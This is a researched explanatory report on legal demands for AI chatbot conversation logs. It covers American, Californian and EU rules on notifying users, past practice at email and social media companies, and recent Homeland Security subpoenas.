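# Should AI companies tell users when their conversation logs are legally demanded?

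## What happens when a legal demand for chat logs reaches an AI company?

Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), usually keep a log of what each user typed and what the chatbot replied. Police, government agencies and parties to lawsuits can use the law to demand these logs, and the company then has to decide whether to tell the user. Lawyers call this notice, which is "prior" if it comes before the company hands anything over and "delayed" if it comes afterwards. Most of the court cases so far are American, and the United States has had a statute on demands of this kind, the Stored Communications Act, since 1986. It is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots, but the companies largely follow its rules.

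### What the provider holds

Messages to ChatGPT or Claude go to the company's servers, and if the user has logged in, the provider saves the conversation so that the user can reopen it later. According to *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, a Washington Post article that ran in the Daily Herald, OpenAI keeps the chats in a personal account until the user deletes them. OpenAI and Anthropic say they remove deleted chats from their servers within 30 days in most cases. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it.

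American law treats content data very differently from non-content data. Anthropic defines content data as the prompts that users submit and the responses they get. Non-content data is everything else about the account, such as the user's name, email address, login times and payment card.

Chat logs can be very intimate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the examples of asking how to get abortion pills or how to escape an abusive relationship. EFF treats chat logs as comparable to email, but they are arguably more revealing, judging by the nature of the records rather than any measurement. People write emails for someone else to read and choose what that person gets to know, whereas they often question a chatbot before they have decided anything. In this respect a chat log is closer to a search history, which prosecutors have used for years. ABC17 News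 recalls the trial of Brian Walshe, whose jury saw Google searches such as "10 ways to dispose of a dead body" before convicting him of murdering his wife. But a search history holds only queries, while a chat log also holds the follow-up questions, the user's explanations and the chatbot's replies.

A review of public records and local news, reported by the Washington Post in August 2026, found chatbot conversations in 12 US court cases over two years. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) gives the figure as "at least 12", and TechSpot points out that much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. In one of the 12 cases, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction, and defense lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one message he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. In Missouri, a student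 who had smashed up 17 parked cars asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me." In a Michigan employment dispute, a tire salesman had asked whether a subpoena could recover deleted emails, and his former employer used the question to argue that he had tried to hide evidence.

These cases are a poor guide to how often providers receive legal demands, because in many of them the provider received none. The Missouri student let officers search his phone, and someone who hands over a phone already knows about the search, so notice from the provider would add little. Other logs came from a user's devices during evidence-gathering in a civil case. In a handful of cases, the company went to the authorities. OpenAI, for example, contacted the FBI about a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI's page *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government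 requests for content and 620 for non-content data in the first half of 2026, up from 75 and 224 in its report on the previous six months.

### The kinds of demand

The main American kinds differ in who issues them, whether a judge looks at them first, and whether they can reach content.

| Demand | Who issues it | Does a judge review it first? | Can it reach content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative subpoena | A government agency, on its own authority | No | Not in practice |
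| Grand jury subpoena | A prosecutor, on behalf of the citizens who decide on charges | No | Not in practice |
| Section 2703(d) order | A court, at the government's request | Yes | Not in practice |
| Search warrant | A court, at the government's request | Yes | Yes |
| Preservation request | Any government agency | No | The provider keeps a copy but hands over nothing |
| Emergency request | Police or another agency | No | Yes, if the provider agrees |
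| Civil subpoena | A lawyer or court clerk, for a party to a lawsuit | Usually not | Not from a provider that the Act covers |
| National security letter | The FBI | No | No |
| Foreign intelligence order | A special federal court | Yes | Yes |

Subpoenas require the least proof. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) describes the test as relevance to the investigation. Section 2703 of the Act, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets out a fixed list of facts the government gets with a subpoena. They are the user's name, address, session times and lengths, start date and type of service, network address, and means of payment, including the card or bank account number. This is enough to identify the owner of an anonymous account and show when they were using it.

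For other non-content records, the government can ask a court for an order under section 2703(d). It must offer "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. The provider may ask the court to cancel or narrow the order if it is unusually large or burdensome.

A search warrant is harder to get than the lesser demands, because the government must show probable cause to expect evidence of a crime and describe specifically what it wants to search. A warrant also gives access to everything the lesser demands do. The House Judiciary Committee's report *Email Privacy Act* (2016) described the scheme as tiered, with the government getting more access when it goes through more legal process.

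A preservation request requires no proof. Under the U.S. Code, a provider that receives one must keep the records it has for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal process, and for another 90 days if the agency asks again. Anthropic counted seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

The Act lets a provider choose whether to comply with an emergency request. The provider may disclose even content if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that disclosure cannot wait. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) asks the officer to explain why there isn't enough time to get ordinary legal process. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

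EFF's *Privacy*, part of a legal treatise, quotes a 2012 ruling by a federal court in California that the Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. A provider covered by the Act therefore may not give a private party the content of a user's messages, though it may give non-content records. This helps explain why the civil cases in the Post's review relied on logs that came from the users' side. On a separate page about civil subpoenas, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before disclosing any data "where legally possible and appropriate".

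National security demands follow other statutes. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets a special court authorize the collection of content in secret. Under one part of the act, the court approves the rules for a whole program rather than each target. The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand basic account records without a judge's approval.

### Why content needs a warrant

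As written, the Stored Communications Act still lets the government read some messages without a warrant. When Congress passed the Act in 1986, storage was scarce, and it treated email stored with a provider for more than 180 days as abandoned. The government could obtain that email with a subpoena or a 2703(d) order if it notified the customer first or got permission to delay notice.

That changed in practice with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states. Steven Warshak ran a Cincinnati company that sold an herbal supplement and signed customers up for repeat shipments without their agreement. In October 2004 investigators asked his email provider, NuVox, to keep copies of all his future messages and not to tell him. They obtained about 27,000 emails using a subpoena in January 2005 and a 2703(d) order that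 May. Warshak didn't learn of either until May 2006.

The Sixth Circuit held that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. It compared an email provider to a post office, where workers could open a sealed letter but the police still need a warrant to do so. *United States v. Miller* (1976) was a difficult precedent, because the Supreme Court had found no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records a customer gives a bank. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that a bank uses those records in its own business, whereas NuVox, the email provider, only carried messages between its customers and other people.

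This last step applies less clearly to a chatbot, because the user's message goes to the provider's own system, which answers it. The judges also said a provider might defeat its users' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their messages. OpenAI scans conversations for signs of danger, and its staff can review the ones the software flags. *Warshak* therefore may not settle the matter for chat logs.

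Still, the warrant rule has spread beyond the Sixth Circuit. In 2016 the House Judiciary Committee found that no other federal appeals court had gone as far, but that the Justice Department had started using warrants for email in all criminal cases soon after the decision and had made this its policy in 2013. The committee voted 28 to 0 for a bill to write the rule into the Act, but the Act still contains the 180-day passage. OpenAI also requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses content to American law enforcement.

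Warshak gained little, because the Sixth Circuit allowed the emails as evidence on the grounds that the agents had relied in good faith on the statute. The government admitted that it had also broken the notice rules, having obtained a 90-day delay and never renewed it. The judges found this irrelevant because the agents already had the emails when the lapse occurred.

The ruling gave users the protection of a judge's scrutiny, but as a side effect they lost their only statutory guarantee that the government would notify them. The Act required the government to tell customers, at least eventually, when it obtained content with a subpoena, but it imposes no such duty when the government serves a warrant on the provider.

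### One warrant, from service to court

Suppose a detective in Ohio suspects a ChatGPT user called Nora of burning down a warehouse for the insurance money. The steps in this hypothetical case follow the Act and OpenAI's policy.

On March 3 the detective sends OpenAI a preservation request. OpenAI copies what it holds on Nora's account, and deleting her chats after that doesn't affect the copy. OpenAI could tell her about the request now, and its policy is that it may do so "when circumstances warrant".

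Two weeks later the detective swears a statement before a judge, who signs a warrant for Nora's prompts and the replies from January and February. Nora is not there and does not know about the warrant. The detective may also ask for a gag order forbidding OpenAI from telling her. He then uploads the warrant through OpenAI's online portal, since the Act does not require an officer to be present.

OpenAI's staff check that the warrant is valid and enforceable, names the officer, unambiguously identifies the account, and states the period and kinds of records sought. They can push back, and in the second half of 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of the 75 cases in which a government asked for content. At this stage, OpenAI's policy is to notify the user before disclosure unless the law prohibits it, with exceptions for cases such as emergencies and hijacked accounts. This is the most important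 notice for Nora because it gives her the only chance to hire a lawyer and object before the detective reads anything.

OpenAI then sends the files. The detective doesn't have to tell Nora, because the rules let him serve the warrant where the seizure happens, which is at the company. If a gag order kept OpenAI from telling her, its policy is to notify her once the order expires.

If prosecutors charge Nora, she will find out anyway. They have to show her lawyer the chats they plan to use, and the lawyer can ask the judge to exclude them. The judge may not protect the chats as confidential legal advice. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive on trial for fraud in New York, had discussed possible defenses with Claude, and the judge ruled that prosecutors could read those chats, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts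 can be used in court*, more than a dozen major US law firms have since advised clients on how to lower this risk.

But suppose the detective reads two months of Nora's conversations and concludes that she had nothing to do with the fire. There is no charge or hearing, and the police can close the file. Only OpenAI is then likely to tell her that they read her conversations. Notice from the provider therefore matters most to people the authorities never accuse.

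### Four questions that people confuse

The decision whether to tell Nora concerns one user and one demand. The provider knows who she is and can notify her by email.

Some legal demands cover many users, and others name nobody. Notebookcheck's *Court ruling against OpenAI* (2026) reports on an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs in a copyright case. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* describes a warrant in which Homeland Security gave the text of some prompts and asked who had written them. In both situations, it is unclear who should receive notice or what it should contain.

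A transparency report is a provider's periodic count of the legal demands it received. The public can learn from such a report that requests for content nearly doubled in six months, but Nora could not learn from it that one of those requests concerned her. EFF therefore asks AI companies for three separate promises: to give users advance notice, to publish transparency reports, and to fight bulk orders in court.

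Deleting chat logs reduces what a legal demand can reach, but it doesn't tell users that a demand has been made. Once a preservation request arrives, the provider must also keep whatever it still holds that day. A provider that erased every chat after 30 days and never gave notice would protect Nora's old conversations quite well, but she would have no way of learning that the police had read last week's.

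## How did email and social media companies come to notify users, and what has notice achieved?

Until the early 2010s, the big American internet companies usually handed over users' data without telling them. By 2014 most of these companies had voluntarily promised to notify users. The change began with Twitter (now X) and WikiLeaks, which published leaked US military and diplomatic documents in 2010.

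### The Twitter order

On December 14, 2010, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia issued a section 2703(d) order for Twitter records. *In Re* (2011), the court's later opinion, lists the targets as WikiLeaks, its founder Julian Assange, the soldier Chelsea Manning, the American computer security researcher Jacob Appelbaum, the Dutch computer security researcher Rop Gonggrijp and the Icelandic member of parliament Birgitta Jónsdóttir. The government wanted their names, addresses and payment details, as well as the times and lengths of their sessions since November 2009 and the IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) they used. It did not ask for the content of any message.

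The court had sealed the order, so Twitter could not tell anyone about it. EFF credits Twitter with fighting for permission to do so. The court unsealed the order on January 5, 2011, according to *In re Twitter Order Pursuant to 2703(d)*, a page on the case by the privacy group EPIC. Twitter then sent Gonggrijp an email dated January 7, which the blog PogoWasRight reproduced in *DOJ subpoenas Twitter account info for WikiLeaks supporters*. Jónsdóttir took the matter to Iceland's justice minister. On January 26 all three asked the court to cancel the order.

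The users lost in March, when Magistrate Judge Theresa Buchanan ruled that they had no right to bring the challenge, because the Stored Communications Act lets a customer contest an order for content and this one covered only records. She considered their arguments anyway. The government's application was still under seal, so the users had to argue against it without having seen it. They argued that most of their tweets had nothing to do with WikiLeaks, so the government couldn't need all the data. Buchanan answered that such orders routinely bring in some useless records. The users also said that the government would be able to map their associations, which would discourage people from associating. She replied that they had already made their posts and associations public. She also held that they had voluntarily given Twitter their IP addresses, since its privacy policy mentioned them, and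 she wasn't persuaded by the suggestion that they hadn't read the policy.

A district judge agreed in November 2011. He also refused to publish a list of any similar orders to other companies, according to the ACLU of Virginia's *In re §2703(d) Orders*. The users appealed and lost again in January 2013.

The one concession the users could cite came from Twitter's own talks with the government. Emptywheel's *The Government's Amended Twitter Order* (2011) quotes the users' motion, which describes a shorter period (November 15, 2009 to June 1, 2010) and a narrower list of data: contact details, login addresses, and information about direct messages among four accounts. Notice got the users a hearing and a reasoned public ruling, but no protection for their records. They also learned that the government was interested in them, which they couldn't have found out alone. PogoWasRight asked at the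 time whether Google and other companies had received such orders too, but a company that had complied under seal could not have answered.

### From one company to twenty

EFF began grading companies in 2011 on how they handled government demands, partly because of what Twitter had done. A company earned a star for notice if it promised to tell users when the government sought their data. EFF accepted exceptions for legal bans, narrowly defined emergencies, and cases where notice would be futile. It considered notice before disclosure the best practice, because that lets the user go to court, but did not always require it.

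Companies scored poorly at first in EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* reports. In 2011, Facebook had one star across all categories, while Comcast, Myspace, Skype and Verizon had none. In the fourth report, *Who Has Your Back?* (2014), 20 of the 26 companies earned the star for notice. Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Yahoo and Tumblr promised notice for the first time, and Google regained the star it had lost a year earlier for adding vague language to its policy. Amazon, AT&T, Comcast, Myspace, Snapchat and Verizon did not earn the star.

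It's hard to say how much of this the scorecard caused. EFF itself attributed the change to the 2013 leaks in which Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed how closely the agency worked with technology companies, which then needed to win back users' trust. ABA Journal's *Tech giants refuse to keep government requests for data secret* gives the same motive. The timing fits, since Facebook and Apple went from half marks or less to full marks in the year after the leaks. The scorecard may have had more influence on the form of the promise, since it gave companies a definition of notice to copy and a public reason to copy it.

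EFF based its stars on what companies promised. It read their terms of service, privacy policies and guidelines for police, and asked them to correct its findings, but it could not check whether a particular user had been notified by email.

*Apple, Facebook, others defy authorities, notify users of secret data demands* (Timberg, 2014), a Washington Post report, describes prosecutors' objection to the new policies: they feared that companies would tip off criminals and give them time to destroy evidence. A provider can preserve the data it holds by copying it before notifying the user, as Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, does. But copying the account doesn't stop a suspect from wiping a phone, warning an accomplice or leaving the country. LinkedIn notifies users by default, and its policy, which EFF singled out for praise, addresses those risks by telling officers who want secrecy to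 get a court order that forbids notice.

### What the companies promise now

Five current policies show how much companies' promises to notify users still differ. They come from Google's page on government requests, Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities*, Apple's transparency report for the second half of 2025, Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* and Automattic's *Legal Guidelines* for WordPress.com. None of the five companies notifies users when the law forbids it, so the table omits that exception.

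| Company | Does notice come before disclosure? | Promised warning | Other exceptions | Is a police request for silence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, by email | No set time | Disabled or hijacked accounts, emergencies | No |
| Meta | Yes | No set time | Child exploitation, emergencies, notice that would be "counterproductive" | No, though Meta may decide that notice would be counterproductive |
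| Apple | The clause gives no timing | No set time | Risk of injury or death, child endangerment, cases where notice is "not applicable" | Not listed as a reason |
| Microsoft | Yes | No set time | Emergencies, child exploitation, hacked accounts | Not listed as a reason |
| Automattic | Yes | Usually at least 7 days | None listed for demands it answers | Only for preservation requests (45 days) and withdrawn demands |

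Google promises to email users before it discloses their data, but it does not say how many days before. That matters a great deal to a user who wants to object, because an email sent an hour ahead would keep the promise. Automattic gives users seven days or until the data is due, whichever is later. If they say within that time that they intend to challenge the demand, Automattic holds the data until the challenge is over. It also sends them a copy of the demand, without which a lawyer would have little basis for a challenge.

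Some of the exceptions are easy to defend. Microsoft's example of counterproductive notice is a hijacked account, where an email may go to the hijacker. Meta also makes an exception for counterproductive notice but doesn't define the term. An officer could argue that it applies to almost any investigation, and Meta would have to decide whether to agree. But Meta tells officers who worry that notice would harm an investigation to obtain "an appropriate court order or other appropriate process", so it evidently doesn't expect them to rely on the exception.

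Automattic is the bluntest about informal requests for secrecy. In a 2024 version of its transparency page, it said it would stay silent only if it was legally prohibited from giving notice, "not just asked nicely by the authorities". It makes a limited exception for preservation requests. If an American agency asks for confidentiality, Automattic keeps the request quiet for 45 days, then tells the user unless a subpoena or warrant with a gag order has arrived. An agency can also ask for silence about a demand that it withdraws before Automattic has disclosed anything. Apple's wording is less clear, because it covers prohibitions in "the legal process" as well as in court orders. An agency that writes its own subpoena could include a prohibition on notice, and Apple doesn't say whether it would treat that as binding.

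In practice, legal bans are by far the biggest exception to notifying users. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received secrecy orders with 32 percent of the American demands it got. Federal authorities obtained 1,473 of these 1,823 orders. Despite its promise of prior notice, Microsoft could not tell the affected users until the orders expired.

Users may not be able to enforce these promises of notice. Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines* state that they create no enforceable rights against Apple and that its policies may change without notice to law enforcement. Still, most of the promises cover more than police demands. In civil cases, for example, Google has a policy of notifying users before it discloses data, and Microsoft gives prior notice unless the law forbids it.

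### What a warned user can do

A user who learns of a subpoena in time can file a motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel it. The company can file one too, but it may have little reason to spend money protecting a user's privacy. The user has more reason to object, and courts will often hear people's objections when someone demands their information from a third party.

If the company complies with a subpoena by the deadline, a court may never review it. A motion to quash puts the subpoena before a judge, and if the company waits for the ruling, that review happens before disclosure.

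A motion to quash can rest on several grounds. The agency may have exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The demand may be so broad as to be oppressive, or its purpose may be to punish someone for speaking. The First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, also gives anonymous speakers some protection. EFF's *Motion to Quash* (2019) combined several of these arguments in a California case where Watchtower, the publishing organization of Jehovah's Witnesses, had used a subpoena to seek an anonymous user's identity. EFF argued that the First Amendment protected the user, even as a foreigner, because the posts were addressed to readers in the United States, and that disclosure would expose the user and others to reprisal and harassment.

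Users are much less able to challenge demands made in criminal investigations. Buchanan explained in the Twitter case that courts in the federal circuit that includes Virginia weigh the infringement of rights against the government's need for the documents, and quash a subpoena if the investigation is malicious or in bad faith. Some other circuits require the government to show a compelling interest and a substantial connection between that interest and the demand, but Buchanan noted that courts using this stricter test also regularly refuse to quash.

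The Twitter ruling leaves users even worse off when the demand is a section 2703(d) order. Buchanan read the Act as allowing customers to challenge only demands for content. But investigators now generally get content with a warrant, which the Act gives customers no similar way to challenge. The right to object therefore applies mainly to a type of demand that the government has largely stopped making.

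A motion to quash usually can't stop a warrant, because a judge has already approved it. The police may search at once, and the person whose data they take has to contest the warrant later, in the criminal case. In July 2013 the Manhattan district attorney obtained 381 warrants for Facebook accounts in an investigation of disability fraud, which barred the company from telling the users. Facebook asked a judge to quash the warrants, lost, and handed over the data while it pursued an appeal. In 2017 New York's highest court ruled that Facebook had no right to appeal the judge's decision. Prosecutors charged 62 of the 381 people, so the other 319 had no criminal case in which to challenge the search.

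Nora, the imaginary ChatGPT user, would be in much the same position. If OpenAI emailed her before disclosing anything, her lawyer could point out a defect in the warrant to the company or the prosecutor, but a court would probably not hear her objection until after the detective had read the chats. If the detective had instead subpoenaed her name and payment details, the same email might have let her stop the disclosure. So notice before disclosure helps users most when the demand is for less revealing data, although disclosing just a name can do a lot of harm to someone who posts anonymously.

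### The Homeland Security subpoenas

Since 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested companies' notice practices more severely than any scorecard, by sending technology companies administrative subpoenas for the identities of people who criticize or track Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), its agency for arrests and deportations. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that DHS had sent hundreds in recent months, citing four government officials and technology employees. *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism* (2026) says the companies confirmed the reports to Military.com. ICE had used the tactic before, sending nearly 500 administrative subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020, according to documents cited by EFF.

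One target was Montco Community Watch, a pair of Facebook and Instagram accounts in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania. Its anonymous operators posted alerts in English and Spanish about ICE agents for about 10,000 followers, according to IBTimes UK's *DHS Sends Subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, and Discord to Identify Americans*. On September 11, 2025, DHS sent Meta two subpoenas for their identities, citing a customs statute. The users went to court, and DHS withdrew both subpoenas on January 16, 2026. A week before sending those subpoenas, DHS had demanded data on six accounts that documented immigration activity in Southern California. It withdrew that demand in November, also after a court challenge. EFF's list of the subpoenas doesn't give the dates when Meta notified the users, but they reached court while the subpoenas were still open, as prior notice is meant to allow.

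Another target was a retired man in Philadelphia who had emailed criticism to a government lawyer. DHS issued a subpoena on October 30, 2025, and withdrew it the following February after he challenged it. Military.com's *Lawsuit* (2026) describes what seems to be the same case, citing EFF's allegations in a suit for government records. By that account, Google received the subpoena within hours of the email, and federal agents visited the man's home, which the subpoena's withdrawal did not prevent.

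Google treated Amandla Thomas-Johnson differently. He was a journalist and international student who had briefly attended a pro-Palestinian protest. ICE issued a subpoena for his data on April 1, 2025, and Google handed the data over on May 8. EFF (2026) wrote in a letter to technology companies that Google had complied without giving him a chance to object. Google emailed him only after disclosing the data, according to a blog post by Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software. Google had more than five weeks to notify him before the disclosure. Unless one of its exceptions applied, it broke its promise to write to the user first.

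The closest thing to a test of the value of prior notice is a comparison with Momodou Taal, another international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest. EFF records two subpoenas for Taal's data from March 2025, both of which the government withdrew. Mysterium VPN says that Taal had advance notice and challenged them. The two men were in similar situations, and the difference seems to have been that Taal received an email in time to challenge the subpoenas. This is only one pair of cases, though, and the evidence that Taal had notice comes from a vendor's blog.

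EFF's list, whose most recent subpoena dates from April 2026, includes six that were challenged in court. DHS withdrew five of them, and EFF gives no result for the sixth. IBTimes UK, which reported the same pattern earlier in the year, pointed out that withdrawing lets DHS avoid a ruling that its demands are unlawful and send the next subpoena to somebody who may not fight.

Companies can also resist without waiting for the user. Reddit questioned one subpoena in the first half of 2025 and objected to others in the second half, and DHS withdrew four in all. In April 2026 DHS asked Google about ten YouTube accounts that had reported on a protest at a Minnesota church, including journalist Georgia Fort's. Google objected within four days. DHS also demanded data on Fort from T-Mobile, which disclosed it the day the subpoena was issued. PayPal took 13 days to comply with a demand about a racial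 justice organization in Minnesota. Fort's protection depended on the provider, and a user can't do much about a same-day disclosure.

These results overstate how well notice works. EFF calls its list incomplete and explains that a subpoena usually becomes public only when a user receives notice and goes to court, or when a company includes it in a transparency report. Reddit alone reported 21 DHS subpoenas in the second half of 2025, and EFF knows of no other company that publishes a separate count. The hundreds of subpoenas that the Times reported presumably include some whose targets never heard from their provider, and others whose targets got the email but had no lawyer or were too frightened to respond. Nobody outside the companies and the government can say how many. The list does support the narrower claim that DHS has repeatedly dropped subpoenas rather than defend them before a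 judge, but users can force that choice only if they know about the subpoena.

Prosecutors have recently used grand jury subpoenas to get around the withdrawals. In February 2026 DHS issued subpoenas to identify "Tired_Thumb", who had posted about an ICE officer, and "podslurp", who had posted an ICE officer's publicly available address information on X. DHS withdrew both, the first after a court challenge, and prosecutors replaced them with grand jury subpoenas. A grand jury's powers don't depend on customs law, so it no longer helps users to argue that the agency exceeded its authority under that law. They are left mainly with free speech and bad faith arguments, which courts have tended to reject in criminal investigations.

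A user who gets a subpoena withdrawn may still not know whether there are other demands for their data. In a California case against DHS, an anonymous user told the court that he had received no confirmation "that no other legal demands are outstanding", and no assurance that the government would not investigate him later. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* records the filing, in which his lawyers counted his case as the fifth of its kind. He would have to rely on another company to tell him about any other subpoena.

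## Does any law require that the user be told?

The law rarely requires a company to tell users that their data has been demanded, whether or not the company has promised to. Some American and European laws require that people be notified in criminal cases, but they place this duty on police and prosecutors, not on the company that holds the data. In the United Kingdom, telling the user can even be a crime.

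### The American government's duty

18 U.S.C. § 2703(b) requires the government to notify customers before it obtains content with a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order, but not when it uses a warrant. The government never has to notify anyone when it obtains only non-content data, even with just a subpoena.

So even if the Act covers chatbots, the government does not have to tell Nora, the imaginary ChatGPT user, that the detective has subpoenaed her payment details or gotten a warrant for her chats.

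Congress seems to have treated a judge's finding of probable cause as a substitute for the customer's chance to object. That is reasonable up to a point, since many customers couldn't afford a lawyer anyway. But the judge hears only from the government, and the customer may know things that would change the decision, such as that someone else was using the account.

Even where the duty to notify applies, it gives the customer little power to stop the demand. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2704, a customer can ask a court to quash the demand by explaining why the records are irrelevant to a legitimate inquiry or how the government broke the Act's rules. The government must respond under oath, but can sometimes answer privately to the judge. The court must enforce the demand if there is reason to believe the inquiry is legitimate and the messages are relevant to it. The customer can't appeal until the case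 is over.

Section 2705(a) also lets the government postpone notice. For a 2703(d) order, the court must grant a delay of up to 90 days if there is reason to believe that notice may endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardize the investigation. For a subpoena, a senior official, such as the agent in charge or the chief prosecutor, can delay notice without a judge by certifying in writing that one of these dangers exists. The government can extend the delay by up to 90 days at a time, and the section sets no limit on the number of extensions.

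When the delay ends, the government must send the customer a copy of the demand and explain the nature of the inquiry, when the request or disclosure took place, and who approved the delay. But a missed deadline may have few consequences, as the lapse in *Warshak* showed. Section 2707 lets people sue for at least $1,000 over knowing or intentional violations, but they have to sue the United States under a separate provision. Section 2703(e) bars them from suing the provider for handing over what a warrant or subpoena demanded.

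### Why a warrant notifies the company

Search warrants normally come with notice. Rule 41 of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* requires the officer to give a copy of the warrant and a receipt to the person from whom, or from whose premises, the officer took the property, or to leave them at the place of the search. If federal agents took Nora's laptop from her home, she would get the papers. If they served a warrant on OpenAI for the same conversations, OpenAI would get the papers because it would be handing over the property. Rule 41 governs federal warrants, so an Ohio detective would follow Ohio's version.

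The rule does cover searches that the owner can't see. When agents search a computer by remote access, they must make reasonable efforts to serve the warrant on the person whose property they searched or who possessed the information. Agents who hacked into Nora's laptop to copy her chats would therefore have to try to tell her, but agents who got the chats from the provider would not, even though her interest in knowing is the same.

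Courts can excuse officers who fail to give the notice that Rule 41 requires. John T. Floyd Law Firm's *Failure to Give Notice of Warrant Excused by Appeals Court* describes the case of John Welch, whose conviction on child pornography charges stood even though officers had not notified him. Rule 41 also permits delayed notice where a statute authorizes it. Section 3103a of the U.S. Code does so, and it lets a court extend the delay, normally by no more than 90 days each time, only if the government gives an updated justification.

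By default, a provider that receives a warrant or subpoena may tell the user, but the Act doesn't require it to. Section 2705(b) lets the government ask a court for a gag order, which it wouldn't need if providers already had to keep quiet. If the gag order is indefinite, the user may never be told. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2019) warned that the government could seize a journalist's emails, texts and phone records without her ever learning of it, even if she was not a target of the investigation. The seizure would also expose her confidential sources.

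Under the Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984, a cable company that receives a court order for a subscriber's personal information in a civil case may disclose the information only if it notifies the subscriber. No federal statute imposes the same duty on chatbot companies.

### California

California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, passed in 2015, requires the state's own police to notify targets in two situations where the federal Act does not. Under section 1546.2 of the state's Penal Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, a government agency that carries out a warrant for electronic information must notify the warrant's identified target at the same time, explain the nature of the investigation and include a copy of the warrant. If the agency obtained the data in an emergency without a warrant, it has three court days to notify the target and explain the emergency.

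The Alameda County District Attorney's *Search Warrant Special Procedures* tells officers in the county, which includes Oakland, that they must give this notice. If the warehouse had burned down in Oakland, the police there would have had to write to Nora when they carried out the warrant. The letter would probably have come too late to stop the disclosure, but another section of the law lets a target ask the court to cancel the warrant or order the data destroyed. Nora could have done this even if prosecutors never charged her.

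A judge can delay notice to the user for up to 90 days at a time if there is reason to believe it may have an adverse result, and the same order forbids the provider to tell anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Properly Barred From Telling USC About Email Warrant* (January 2026) reported that a California appeals court had upheld such an order. Los Angeles police had obtained a warrant for a University of Southern California graduate student's email account, and Microsoft had wanted to tell a trusted university official about the warrant.

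When the delay ends, the police owe the target more than they would have at the start. They must supply a copy of all the data they obtained, or a summary listing the number and types of records and the dates they span, and they must state the court's reasons for the delay. In a chatbot case, this would let the user see which conversations the police had read.

If a warrant has no identified target, the agency must report it to the state's Department of Justice within three days, and the department publishes the report online within 90 days of receiving it. No other provision in the laws discussed here requires public notice when the police don't yet know whom to notify.

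The California law has two large gaps. It binds only state and local agencies, not federal ones such as Homeland Security and the FBI. It also doesn't cover subpoenas that agencies serve on providers. The California Law Revision Commission identified this as an unresolved problem and recommended a law requiring notice to the customer in those cases. The California law does, however, confirm that providers are free to tell users about any demand unless a court has ordered a delay.

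### Civil subpoenas

In federal civil cases, Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party that subpoenas documents before trial to send a copy to every other party before serving it. A user who is a party to the case therefore learns of the subpoena in time to object. But if two companies are in a lawsuit and one subpoenas OpenAI for the account details of an employee who isn't a party, Rule 45 doesn't require that company or OpenAI to tell the employee.

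Courts have partly filled this gap for anonymous speakers. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that a company trying to identify anonymous critics must first make an effort to notify them, for example by posting on the message board they had used. This works for critics who posted publicly, but a plaintiff can't reach a chatbot user this way, so the provider is the obvious one to pass on the notice. OpenAI promises to notify users where it considers this legally possible and appropriate.

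### The European Union

The EU has had a single procedure for obtaining data from a provider in another member country since August 18, 2026, according to *The Use of Electronic Evidence in the European Area of Freedom*. Under the e-Evidence Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1543*, 2023), a judge in France can send a production order directly to a company's office in Ireland. A judge must approve an order for content, and the offense must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A public prosecutor can approve an order for the user's name and billing details.

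Article 13, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2023), requires the authority that issued the order to inform the person "without undue delay" and explain how they can challenge the order in court. This applies even if a judge approved the order, contrary to the American idea that a judge's approval makes notice unnecessary. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation, notice is required because it "enables effective review and judicial redress". People who never face charges also have a right to challenge the order.

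The authority may delay or omit notice under its national law while certain conditions hold, such as a risk to the investigation. It must record its reasons in the case file and include a short justification in the certificate it sends the company. But no judge has to approve the delay unless national law requires it, and the user can't contest the reasons without seeing them. There is also no duty to inform anyone about a preservation order, which requires the company to keep the data for 60 days and can be extended by another 30.

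Users will usually learn of a demand too late to prevent disclosure. According to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, the official summary of the EU regulation, a company has 10 days to send the data, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation doesn't require the authority to inform the user before those deadlines.

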